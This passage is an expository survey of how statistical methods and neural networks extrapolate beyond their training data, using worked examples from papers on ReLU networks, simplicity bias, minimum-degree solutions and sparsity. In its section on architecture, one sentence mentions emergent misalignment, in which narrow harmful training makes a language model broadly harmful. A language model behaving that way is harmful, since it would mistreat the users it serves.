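A partial check is to hold back a strip at the edge of the data, where rival continuations begin to differ. In 300 trials on the sine, this method selected the sine and cosine features every time, while cross-validation, which holds back examples from throughout the window, selected them 81 percent of the time. However, the correct features were among the options, and the method cannot rule out a wrong continuation that differs from the true function only beyond the strip.

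No law like Kepler's governs how a model treats people, but engineers can sometimes build the required structure into a system. If software replaces every date with the day of the week before passing a request to the model, the date cannot make next year's requests unfamiliar. This guarantees that the model will treat two Mondays alike, which may be a mistake if one of them is a public holiday. For images, *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that recognition can still succeed after an extreme change of background if the change alters few enough pixels and never affects the correct label.

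### Additive structure

A function of two inputs is additive if f(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) for some functions a and b. Its values on the two axes then fix its value everywhere, because

f(x, y) = f(x, 0) + f(0, y) − f(0, 0).

Suppose f(x, y) = a(x) + b(y). If f(0, 0) = 2, f(3, 0) = 5 and f(0, 4) = 7, then f(3, 4) = 5 + 7 − 2 = 10, no matter how jagged a and b are. If each of the three measured values is off by at most 0.01, the result is off by at most 0.03, however far (x, y) is from the axes. This method also needs few examples. Ten inputs that take ten values each have 10 billion combinations, but we can determine the function from only 91 measurements by changing one input at a time from a baseline.

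These results assume that x and y do not interact. An interaction term c·x·y is zero on both axes, so data there cannot detect it, but it adds 12c at (3, 4). If c could be anything from −0.1 to 0.1, the range of possible values at that point would have a width of 2.4, and with no limit on c the width would be infinite. A single reading at (3, 4) that differs from 10 would show that additivity fails. A reading of 10 would be consistent with additivity, though an interaction could still appear elsewhere.

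*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) proves that data on the axes can determine some interactions when random noise enters before a nonlinear step. An example is Y = exp(x + y + noise). On the axis y = 0, the noise pushes x + noise to values that x alone never takes, so the spread of the outputs shows how the exponential behaves there. The theorem also requires that the output always increases with the noise, that the noise has no upper or lower limit, and that the functions are analytic. It excludes interactions built from polynomials alone.

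Another of the theorem's conditions, that every noisy term depends on at least two inputs, is harder to justify. It rules out the alternative formula Y = (exp(x) + exp(y) − 1)·exp(noise), which data on the axes cannot rule out because it produces the same outputs on both axes, with the same probabilities, as the first formula. But at x = y = 2, the median output is 54.6 under the first formula and 13.8 under the alternative.

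Šola and colleagues tested their method on laboratory screens of cancer drugs, training on single drugs and predicting the effects of combinations. On one data set, its mean squared error was 1.05, against 1.68 for a purely additive network and 2.52 for an ordinary network. On another, the additive network did better, with an error of 0.73 against 0.82 for their method. These errors are measured in units of the variance of the training responses, so an error of 1.05 means the typical prediction was off by about as much as the single-drug results normally vary.

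Additivity often fails in the cases that matter most for how a model treats people. A chatbot can reasonably explain cocktails to an adult and fractions to a child, but it should respond differently when a child asks about cocktails. Some models are additive by construction. Many credit scorecards, for example, add points for each fact about an applicant, so changing one fact at a time is enough to work out the score for every combination.

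### Stable extrapolation with many inputs

The September 2026 paper by Adcock and colleagues concerns functions whose input has many coordinates, possibly infinitely many. Every coordinate lies between −1 and 1 in the training examples and between −ω and ω in the new inputs, where ω is above 1. The function must be bounded and holomorphic, meaning analytic when its inputs are extended to complex numbers. It must also be smoother in some coordinates than in others. A number bᵢ measures how soon smoothness may fail in coordinate i, and these numbers must shrink fast enough as i increases.

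Under these conditions, the largest error anywhere in the bigger box shrinks roughly like m^(1−1/p), where m is the number of examples and p, between 0 and 1, is smaller when the bᵢ shrink faster. This is the same rate as inside the original box. It holds as long as

ζ(ω) < (1 + ε/Σbᵢ)^(p/(2−p)),

where ζ is the function defined above and ε sets how far the function stays holomorphic in all coordinates together. A faster rate, with a smaller p, comes with a smaller permitted box.

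One of the paper's test functions is a product of 32 factors proportional to 1/(xᵢ + 1 + 2i²), so the first factor becomes infinite at x₁ = −3 and the second at x₂ = −9. The theorem guarantees convergence only for ω below 1.34. Halving the guaranteed error takes about 5.5 times as many examples at ω = 1.1 and about 110 times as many at ω = 1.2. In experiments, a polynomial fit kept improving at ω = 1.8. This suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary, though good results on one function do not establish a guarantee for the whole class.

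The theorem also limits the effect of noise. If every reading can be off by one millionth and p = 1/2, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.0001, apart from constant factors. Extrapolation slows learning relatively little here because learning a function of many inputs is already slow inside the original box. With one input, the fit inside the box improves exponentially fast, but stable extrapolation requires giving up that speed.

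The required smoothness is plausible in parts of science and engineering, where mathematicians have proved that the solutions of many differential equations depend holomorphically on their parameters. No comparable result covers behavior toward people. A rule that treats users differently once they turn 18 is not even continuous in age, and a written request is not a list of numbers, each less important than the last.

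### Assumptions about derivatives and noise

In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) bound a function outside the data by limiting its derivatives. The analyst chooses an order q and assumes that, in every direction, the q-th derivative stays everywhere between its smallest and largest values in the region the data cover. This gives upper and lower bounds on the function, which are equal inside that region and usually differ outside it. With q = 1, the method resembles the Lipschitz bounds of the previous section, except that the limits on how steeply the function can rise and fall come from the data and can differ from each other.

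For the sine curve observed from −π to π, the slope ranges from −1 to 1, so with q = 1 the value at 2π must lie between −3.14 and 3.14. This interval contains the true value, 0, and excludes the Taylor polynomial's 12. But the q = 1 assumption fails for some very simple functions. If x² is observed between 0 and 1, its slope ranges from 0 to 2, which gives bounds of 1 and 5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. With q = 2 the method gives exactly 9, because the second derivative of x² is 2 everywhere. Both versions fit the data perfectly, so we can't use the data to choose between them.

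Pfister and Bühlmann also propose a score, the distance between the bounds divided by the typical size of the noise. A score above 1 means that the ambiguity about the average output exceeds the noise. The score does not measure whether the assumption about derivatives is true. For example, a chatbot's replies might grow gradually firmer as users become ruder, until a rule ends the conversation at some threshold. Data from mildly rude users would not show that jump. Knowing that the system contains no such rule would support the assumption, but a trained network can also develop a threshold that nobody programmed.

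*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) obtains information about a function beyond the observed inputs by assuming that noise is added to the input before the function is applied, so that Y = g(X + noise) instead of g(X) + noise. Suppose g is increasing, the largest observed x is 2, and the noise ranges from −1 to 1. The outputs at x = 2 then range from g(1) to g(3), and because g is increasing, the highest of them correspond to inputs near 3. If the noise were added after g was applied, the outputs would contain no information about g beyond 2.

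If noise is added before g is applied, g is strictly increasing and twice differentiable, and the noise is unbounded, then the distribution of outputs within the data provably determines the distribution everywhere. If the noise is added after g is applied, the width is infinite under the same conditions. Real samples allow much less extrapolation than the theorem suggests, because large noise values are rare. If the noise is normally distributed, only about one value in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the mean, and only about one in 3.5 million is more than five.

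Shen and Meinshausen tested the method on air-quality data by training networks on the lowest quarter of hydrocarbon readings and predicting nitrogen oxides at higher ones. The predictions stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training range and then drifted, while ordinary regression with the same networks gave predictions that varied widely between training runs. Unlike the derivative bounds, the method can in principle determine a single continuation, but the user must know where the noise comes from.

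For some systems that deal with people, an engineer does know where the noise enters. Suppose a website estimates each visitor's age from a photograph and applies stricter limits to visitors with lower estimates. The error enters before the decision, so records of how the site treats 16-year-olds also show how it treats people whose estimated age is 19. In a chatbot, the noise enters at the end, because the program computes a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random. Asking the same question a thousand times therefore gives a good estimate of the answers to that question, but no information about the answers to a question nobody has asked.

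## How trained neural networks behave outside their data

Outside the range of its training data, a neural network's output depends on its architecture and training method. These make some ways of extrapolating more likely than others, and for small networks researchers can often predict which.

### Straight lines beyond the data

A network with one input and one hidden layer of 12 ReLU units adds up 12 terms of the form a·max(0, wx + b). Each term is zero on one side of the point x = −b/w and a straight line on the other, so the function consists of straight pieces with at most 12 bends. In a deeper network, a unit can add a bend wherever its input crosses zero. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) proves that a wide network with one input and random parameters has, on average, about as many bends as units. The number of bends is always finite, so the function is a straight line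 beyond the last one. With many inputs, the same is true along any ray, a path from the origin in a fixed direction, because a single number gives the position on the ray.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 12 hidden units to approximate x² between −3 and 3. With 5 data points, the network used 10 bends and had an error of 0.399. With 150 points, it used 12 bends and had an error of 0.052, so the extra data mainly improved the placement of the bends. Beyond x = 3 there are no data to place another bend, and the network continues in a straight line. If that line matches the value and slope of x² at x = 3, the network computes 6x − 9 from there. At x = 6 this gives 27 instead of 36, and at x = 30 it gives 171 instead of 900.

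Even between data points, the positions of the bends are hard to predict. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) finds that the bends may or may not pass through training points, and leaves open exactly where they fall for general data. It also describes a result by Shevchenko and colleagues for a training set of two points, with output 2 at both x = −10 and x = 10. Under their idealized version of training, the best function must bend somewhere between the two points.

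A ReLU network's architecture guarantees that its output eventually becomes a straight line along any ray, but this could happen very far out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that it happens quickly for networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of very wide layers and very small training steps. At distance t along a ray, the slope differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks like 1/t, so going ten times as far out cuts the difference to about a tenth.

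They then tested ordinary networks with two or four layers, using more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded 100 outputs along each from the edge of the data to about ten times as far beyond it, and fitted a straight line to those outputs. More than 96 percent of the fits had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means perfectly straight. This threshold is demanding, because between x = 1 and x = 11 the curve x² has an R² of about 0.96 and √x about 0.98.

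As the theorem implies, the networks failed to extend quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which bends at the origin but is straight along every ray. They also did well on linear functions when the training data surrounded the origin. A ReLU network trained on y = 2x for only positive x could learn 2·max(0, x), which fits those data perfectly but returns 0 for every negative x. When Xu and colleagues restricted some inputs to one sign, or held one input constant, the errors were much larger.

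An engineer can use this behavior by building the nonlinear part of a problem into the architecture. For example, the length of the shortest route to a town can be found by adding the shortest distance to each neighboring town to the length of the road from there, then taking the minimum. If the architecture takes the minimum, the trainable parts only have to learn the addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues trained such networks on graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and tested them on graphs with 50 to 70 nodes and longer edges. The networks extrapolated well when the training graphs were varied enough. As with Kepler's law, this success depended on knowing the form of the answer in advance.

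### Units that flatten out, and units that only seem to

Some units saturate, meaning their output approaches a fixed limit as their input grows. A sigmoid unit approaches 0 or 1, and a tanh unit approaches −1 or 1. Far along a ray, such units in the first layer settle near their limits, so the later layers receive nearly constant inputs and the network's output flattens. The level it reaches can differ from the last value in the data. When Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, where the largest value is 9, its output leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

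GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. A single GELU unit approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other, but a trained network usually contains units facing both ways, so its output can grow in both directions. In a network of 64 GELU units that Rocha and colleagues trained on x², 34 units faced right and 30 faced left. The output grew on both sides, but at x = 200 it was only about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. Of 15 such networks, 14 grew in both directions. In the exception, all units faced the same way, and the output went flat on one side.

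A network is better at extending a curve beyond its training range if its units compute a similar function. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks could extend a tanh function if the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks whose units square their input extended quadratic functions, but four-layer ones did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

### Drift to the best constant answer

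Image classifiers often behave quite differently from these small networks. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less familiar, the outputs often drift toward the best constant answer, the one that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data, such as 30 percent cats and 70 percent dogs. For a network trained with squared error, it is the average target.

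The experiments covered eight datasets: two general photograph collections (CIFAR10 and ImageNet), household objects, two sets built from related categories of animals and things, skin lesions, faces, and Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included noisy or blurred pictures, sketches, and patients from other countries. A separate classifier, trained to distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs, measured unfamiliarity. The more easily it could tell them apart, the closer the networks' outputs generally were to the best constant.

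The pattern appeared with three loss functions, which trained networks to predict class probabilities, rewards, or a mean and standard deviation. The predicted standard deviation rose on unfamiliar inputs. It would have fallen if all outputs had simply shrunk toward zero, so shrinking cannot be the whole explanation.

Kang and colleagues propose a two-part mechanism. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. First, training makes the matrices respond strongly to the few directions that familiar inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs line up with those directions less well, so their signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases dominate. Second, the biases alone produce roughly the best constant answer. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to that answer. Their mathematical explanation covers a simplified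 network whose final bias reflects the labels of the examples nearest the decision boundary. This bias gives the best constant only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

Sometimes, however, the signal grew stronger and the outputs moved away from the constant. This happened with handwritten digits that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier, and with faces covered in speckled noise that were given to a network that estimates age from a photograph. The age network predicted higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce an extreme answer if it exaggerates a feature that the network relies on.

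The evidence for text is also weaker than for images. It comes from the Amazon reviews alone. The researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, in order to enlarge the shift. Models tend to be less confident on inputs they misclassify, so this selection may explain some of the measured drift.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the drift with straight-line growth by pointing to differences between the networks. The growth appears in networks with few inputs and unlimited outputs, whereas image classifiers take many inputs, output probabilities and usually rescale their internal signals. Rescaling cannot be essential to the drift, because Kang and colleagues saw the same weakening in networks without it. The experiments also moved away from the training data in different ways. Xu and colleagues used increasingly large inputs, but pixel brightness has a maximum,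 so a sketch or a rotated digit differs from the training images mainly in its pattern.

A ReLU classifier can still be overconfident far from its training data when its outputs are limited to probabilities. If the gap between its two scores grows from zero by 0.5 per unit of distance, the gap is 10 after 20 units, and the standard softmax function converts that to a probability of 99.995 percent for the leading class.

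### Making the default answer a cautious one

If a network tends to fall back on the best constant answer, an engineer can try to make that answer safe. Kang and colleagues had a network either name one of ten classes or abstain. A correct class earns 1 point, a wrong class loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. When the classes are equally common, always naming the same one earns 0.1·1 + 0.9·(−4) = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant answer is to abstain.

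They trained networks to predict the reward of each option and then take the option with the highest prediction. As they added noise to the pictures, the predictions drifted toward −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and the networks abstained more often. Ordinary classifiers kept naming classes. On four datasets the two methods earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictors did increasingly better as the images became less familiar. (Kang and colleagues say that other methods probably do better still.)

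The default is cautious only if the training data and the rewards make it so. Suppose a network uses the same rewards to label files as harmless or dangerous, and 90 percent of its training files are harmless. Always answering "harmless" earns an average of 0.9·1 + 0.1·(−4) = 0.5 points, more than it would earn by abstaining. Its answers on unfamiliar files would then drift toward "harmless". Raising the penalty for an error from 4 points to 10 reduces the average to −0.1 and makes abstaining the default. An engineer can do this calculation before training, but still has to test whether the drift occurs on the kinds of input that matter.

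### How training picks one fitting function

Each training step changes the parameters to correct the output at some examples, which also moves the output at other inputs. The size of this side effect depends on gradients, which list how sensitive an output is to each parameter. If the gradients at two inputs point in similar directions, correcting one output moves the other. A formula by Pedro Domingos adds up these effects. The output at a new input equals its value before training plus the corrections at all the training examples, each weighted by its gradient similarity to the new input. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to the average output under common randomized training methods. Two inputs can be far apart as images and still have similar gradients, so the distance that affects the network's output may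 differ from the one an engineer would choose.

For the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input. Suppose both weights start at zero and the only training example is the input (1, 2) with output 5. Every gradient step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2), so they end at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the only point in that direction that fits the example. Of all the weights that fit, these have the smallest w₁² + w₂², so this outcome is called minimum-norm fitting. At the input (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the training input, the output stays at 0 throughout training. The weights (5, 0) fit the example equally well but give 10 at (2, −1). Since weights that fit the example can give any value there, the output of 0 is a result of the training method.

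For most networks there is no such simple calculation, but random sampling of the parameters shows a strong bias toward simple functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2^128 possible functions, about 3·10^38. Some functions appeared again and again, although even ten billion random parameter settings would almost certainly produce no function twice if all functions were equally likely. A curve fitted to the frequencies gives the most common function a probability of about 1 percent and implies that probabilities vary by about 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were simple, meaning that a compression method could greatly shorten the list of their 128 outputs.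 A similar pattern appeared in a four-layer image network labeling 1,000 CIFAR10 pictures.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) varied the strength of this preference to test whether it matters. They trained tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2·10^19 functions fit such a training set, and one picked at random does no better than guessing on the other inputs. When the target was simple, networks with the usual strong preference did well. Networks that started with much larger random weights had a weaker preference and did significantly worse, although their simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, so a preference for simple ones has to be very strong to outweigh that growth. All the networks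 did poorly on highly complex targets.

In these experiments, training produced roughly the same functions as sampling parameters at random and keeping those that fit the training data. Much of the preference for simple functions therefore seems to come from the architecture and the starting weights, and less of it from the training method. (Researchers dispute whether similar counting arguments can predict a model's goals.) The test inputs were a random half of all inputs, so each of the seven features took both values in training. Simplicity has a different effect when a feature never varies in training.

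### Minimum-degree solutions

Suppose every input is a list of variables that are each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs can be written as a sum of products like 3, 2x₁ and −x₁x₂x₄, and the degree of a product is the number of variables it contains. Of the functions that fit the training data, the minimum-degree solution is the one with the least weight on the highest-degree products, then on the next highest, and so on. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) showed that several kinds of network come close to this solution when some combinations of the variables' values never occur in training.

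Take the target x₁·x₂ and train only on examples with x₁ = +1. In those examples the target always equals x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output, x₁·x₂ | Minimum-degree output, x₂ | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |

The learner returns x₂ because it has degree 1 and x₁·x₂ has degree 2. That function is right on every training example and wrong whenever x₁ = −1. If x₂ records whether a review contains "good" or "bad" and x₁ = −1 means that "not" comes before that word, a model trained without negations would treat "not good" as praise. More examples of the same kind would not help, since x₁·x₂ + (1 − x₁)·g fits them perfectly for any function g.

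The connection with minimum-norm fitting is easiest to see in a network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the output weights. In such a network with d inputs, products of two inputs are typically weaker than single inputs by a factor of about √d, so using them takes larger weights. As a simplified case, suppose a network with 15 inputs has the output a·x₂ + c·x₁x₂/√15. To fit the data, a + c/√15 must equal 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy this give the function (15/16)·x₂ + (1/16)·x₁x₂. When x₁ = −1, its output is 0.875·x₂, which is close to the minimum-degree solution, x₂, and far from the correct answer, −x₂. Abbe and colleagues prove that for many types of unit, the difference between the learned function and the minimum-degree solution approaches zero as the number of inputs grows.

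The minimum-degree solution never uses an input that stayed fixed during training. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) gives a short proof. If a fitting function does use such an input, replacing the input with its fixed value lowers the degree without changing any training output, so the original function did not have minimum degree. If the target depends on that input, a learner that finds the minimum-degree solution must therefore be wrong on some inputs.

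On unseen inputs, a learned function can even produce values outside the range of possible answers. Abbe and colleagues trained a small transformer on x₁·x₂ with only the combination (−1, −1) missing, and it learned approximately x₁ + x₂ − 1. At the missing combination this equals −3, though every correct output is +1 or −1.

The preference for the minimum-degree solution is weaker in some architectures. Ordinary multilayer networks learned a mixture of that solution and the true function, and high learning rates could increase the true function's share. With no irrelevant inputs, a transformer almost recovered a product of four inputs, one of which was fixed in the training data, but adding a few irrelevant inputs restored the preference.

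Language models usually have a causal mask, which lets each position use only earlier ones, and this can also weaken the preference. Abbe and colleagues tried eight placements of the two relevant inputs among 16. Without explicit position information, the true function's share was about half in two placements, 15 percent in a third and at most 6 percent in the others. With position information, which most language models have in some form, it was 17 percent in one placement and at most 2 percent in the others. When the fixed input changes sign, even a share of one half does not give the right answer, because the two parts cancel and leave an output near zero.

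### The same training, a different answer

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) proves that a record of every step of a training run is not enough to work out what the network does on a new input. For any smooth network whose parameters change during training, and any input z outside the training set, there is a second smooth network that has the same training losses, outputs on the training examples and parameter values at every step, but its output at z changes differently.

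The proof adapts the bump function from the first section. Let F(w, x) be the first network's output for parameters w and input x. Define the second network as

G(w, x) = F(w, x) + b(x)·s(w),

where b is a smooth bump that is zero at every training input and 1 at z, and s is a smooth function of the parameters that is 0 at the start of training and 5 at the end. On the training inputs the added term is always zero, so it changes neither the outputs nor their gradients, and both networks take exactly the same steps. At z, however, training raises G by 5 more than it raises F.

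This is consistent with the formula that Guo and colleagues extended, which uses the network's gradient at the new input. The added term changes that gradient, which the record of the training examples does not contain. The second network is artificial, and no engineer would build it. Knowledge of the architecture, such as a limit on how sharply the output can vary, rules it out.

Litman and Guo also prove that such a limit makes prediction possible. If the data lie on a surface of dimension k and the network has m well-behaved derivatives there, with m greater than k/2, the part of the test behavior that training behavior does not determine shrinks like h^(m − k/2), where h is the fill distance. On a two-dimensional surface with m = 3, halving the fill distance cuts the bound to a quarter. On a 20-dimensional surface, the theorem requires at least 11 derivatives. The theorem does not cover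 inputs off the surface.

### What the architecture settles

Architecture alone often determines the general form of a network's output outside the training data. An engineer can tell before training that a ReLU network's output will eventually follow straight lines, and that the output of a network of sigmoid units will stay within limits set by its output weights. The slopes of the ReLU network's lines and the heights of the sigmoid network's plateaus depend on the data, the starting weights and the training method. Predicting a minimum-degree solution also requires knowing which combinations of inputs are missing from the data.

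Predictable extrapolation can still be unwanted. If a drug's benefit rises with the dose throughout the data, a ReLU network will probably continue the rise in a straight line past the dose at which the drug becomes toxic. Knowing how an architecture usually extrapolates also isn't enough to predict every behavior outside the data. One example is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a language model broadly harmful.

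None of the experiments described so far used a large language model. The only transformer Kang and colleagues tested was DistilBERT, a compact text model with about 66 million parameters, and Abbe and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of 15 or 16 numbers. The evidence for straight-line extension and for the simplicity of random functions comes from other kinds of network. Litman and Guo's theorem applies to a smooth transformer of any size, but the rival network they construct would not be an ordinary transformer.

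Rocha and colleagues argue that transformers also extrapolate in straight lines because each block contains a small feedforward network. But a language model's possible inputs and internal vectors are bounded, so a text cannot be moved indefinitely far in one direction, as a number can.

It is also uncertain whether large models drift toward a constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs. For a model that predicts the next token, the best constant prediction gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training text. A model that always made this prediction would produce a jumble of common words, but chatbots usually answer strange requests in fluent sentences. If large models have a default for unfamiliar requests, it is probably more specific, such as a typical kind of reply, and engineers would have to find it by testing.

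## Which features the data must cover

Every new input differs from all the training examples in some respect, if only in its date. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1946 how hard it is to say which of these differences matter. Suppose an object is "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030 and blue after that. Every green emerald examined so far fits the description "grue" as well as it fits "green", but in 2031 a green emerald will still be green and a grue one will be blue.

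Whether "green" is a simpler description than "grue" depends on the vocabulary. In English, only "grue" needs a date in its definition, because it means green until 2030 and blue thereafter. Goodman countered with a second word, "bleen", which means blue until 2030 and green thereafter. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to explain "green", which they would define as grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter.

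*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) restates the riddle for machine learning. Suppose an engineer trains a classifier to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training image. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 if that pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. XOR returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The rules "x" and "x XOR y" therefore give the same answer on every training image and opposite answers on every image where the pixel is yellow. Nobody expects a real classifier to start calling cats dogs because of one pixel, but the justification for that confidence has to come from something other than the training images.

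### New inputs that are merely rare in training

The standard theory of learning covers new inputs from the training distribution. It measures the richness of a class of rules by its VC-dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes below t, no above it" have a VC-dimension of 1, because none of them can label the lower of two points "no" and the higher one "yes". A 1989 theorem by Blumer and colleagues shows that with enough examples relative to the VC-dimension, every rule in the class that fits them all will probably have a low error on new examples from the same distribution.

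Aaronson and colleagues first extend this theorem with a likelihood ratio between the two distributions. Let ε be the tolerable error on new inputs. The weight ratio ρ is the largest number such that every event with probability p ≥ ε among the new inputs has a probability of at least ρ·p in training. If ρ is 0.1, a model that errs on 1 percent of new inputs must also err on at least 0.1 percent of the training distribution. About ten times as many training examples as usual are therefore enough to detect the error.

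ρ is zero for the yellow pixel because it appears with probability 1 in the new images and 0 in the training images, so no number of training images can reveal the XOR rule. The same is true of any kind of input that never occurs in training.

### The sparsity theorem

To cover such inputs, Aaronson and colleagues assume that the right answer depends on only a few features. A rule is k-sparse if it uses at most k of the n features that describe an input. Their theorem requires

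m ≥ C · (d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

training examples, where d is the VC-dimension of the permitted rules on any fixed set of k features, δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and C is a constant. Suppose the true rule f is k-sparse. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted k-sparse rule h that fits all m examples has an error of at most ε on the new inputs, provided that the features used by h or f have the same joint distribution there as in training. All other features can change in any way, including to values that never occurred before.

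The proof first bounds the error on the training distribution. There are at most nᵏ ways to choose which k features a rule uses, and combining that many classes of rules raises the VC-dimension to at most 4d + 10k·ln n. The 1989 theorem then guarantees that every fitting rule h has a low error on that distribution. The probability that h and f disagree is the same on the new inputs, because disagreement depends only on the features that at least one of them uses, and those features have the same joint distribution as before.

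Because of the logarithm, finding the relevant features takes little data even when there are many candidates. With k = 3 relevant features among n = 10,000, there are about 167 billion possible triples, but k·ln n is about 28. With 10 million features, k·ln n rises to about 48.

If there are 10,000 yes-or-no features and the rule depends on only three of them, counting the possible rules gives a specific sample size. Each triple of features allows 256 rules, so there are about 4·10¹³ rules in all. A rule with an error rate above 1 percent fits m random examples with a probability below 0.99ᵐ. With about 3,600 examples, the chance that any such rule fits them all is below 1 percent. Those examples are a tiny fraction of the 10^3010 possible inputs, but three yes-or-no features have only eight combinations, and 3,600 examples can cover each of them hundreds of times.

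The distributions do not have to match exactly. If the weight ratio on the relevant features is at least r, the theorem still holds with roughly 1/r times as many examples.

### Why the learned model's features count too

A model can fail on new inputs even when they match the training data on every feature that determines the right answer. Aaronson and colleagues give an example. Suppose the true rule is f = x₁, and x₂ is 0 in every training example. The rule h = x₁ XOR x₂ fits the training data perfectly. But if x₂ is 1 in every new input, h is always wrong, even though x₁ has the same distribution as before.

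| x₁ | x₂ | True rule, x₁ | Learned rule, x₁ XOR x₂ | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The theorem's guarantee does not apply to h here because h uses x₂, whose distribution has changed. It would apply to a model that learned to use x₁ from the same examples. Two models with identical training records can therefore be safe on different kinds of new input, so an engineer has to find out which features each model uses.

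The training data must also match the new inputs in how features occur together. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each equal 1 half the time, but they are always equal in training and always opposite in the new inputs. Each feature has the same distribution in both sets, yet a model that learned to predict x₁ when the true rule was x₂ is always right in training and always wrong on the new inputs. Limiting the model to rules that use a single feature would not help, because both of these rules use only one.

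### Directions instead of single features

A rule can be simple without being sparse. For example, a rule based on a picture's average brightness depends on every pixel, but only through one weighted sum. To cover such cases, Aaronson and colleagues consider rules that depend only on k weighted sums of the features. Rotating the coordinates can turn a rule that uses one feature into a rule that uses many, but it doesn't change the number of weighted sums the rule needs. The guarantee has the same form as before, except that the training data and the new inputs must match on the weighted sums that the learned model and the true rule use.

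This flexibility requires many more examples. There are k·n weights to choose, or 30,000 for k = 3 and n = 10,000, compared with 28 for the search term for single features. The number of examples must grow at least in proportion to n, because even the rules that check whether one weighted sum is positive have a VC-dimension of n.

The rule applied to the sums also needs a restriction. Suppose it returns 1 when the whole-number part of a sum is odd and 0 when it is even. Adjusting only the weights can then produce any labels on arbitrarily many suitably chosen inputs, so fitting the data would guarantee nothing about new inputs. The theorem does give finite sample sizes for ReLU networks of a fixed size.

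### A test on census data

Aaronson and colleagues also tried sparsity on the 2024 American Community Survey. They trained logistic regressions on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested them on 58,797 Texans. Of the 711 columns in the data, 287 came from features chosen for predicting income. A penalty on the weights controlled how many columns each model used.

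| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on the two income groups. As the number of columns used rose from 102 to 702, accuracy in Texas fell by more than nine points, while accuracy on held-out Californians barely changed. An engineer with only Californian data would have no reason to prefer the sparser model. The denser models used columns whose distributions differed more between the states, as expected from the theory.

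The experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem itself. The researchers compared the columns one at a time, so they did not check the joint match that the theorem requires. They describe the result as an association. The penalty also limits the size of the weights, so some of the loss in Texas may come from large weights rather than the number of columns. The best model used about 100 columns, far more than the handful in the theorem's most striking examples.

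### Bounds that compare whole distributions

An older approach compares the distributions without singling out any features. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

error on new inputs ≤ error on the training distribution + D + λ.

The discrepancy D is the largest difference, over all pairs of candidate models, between how often the two models disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on new inputs. λ is the smallest sum of training error and error on new inputs that any single candidate achieves. If the training error is 2 percent, D is 5 percent and λ is 3 percent, the error on new inputs is at most their sum, 10 percent.

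Estimating D takes only unlabeled inputs. In principle, an engineer can do it with a classifier that distinguishes new inputs from training inputs, like the one Kang and colleagues used to measure unfamiliarity. However, for models with a VC-dimension of 10, the published allowance for sampling error is about 20 percentage points even with 100,000 inputs from each distribution.

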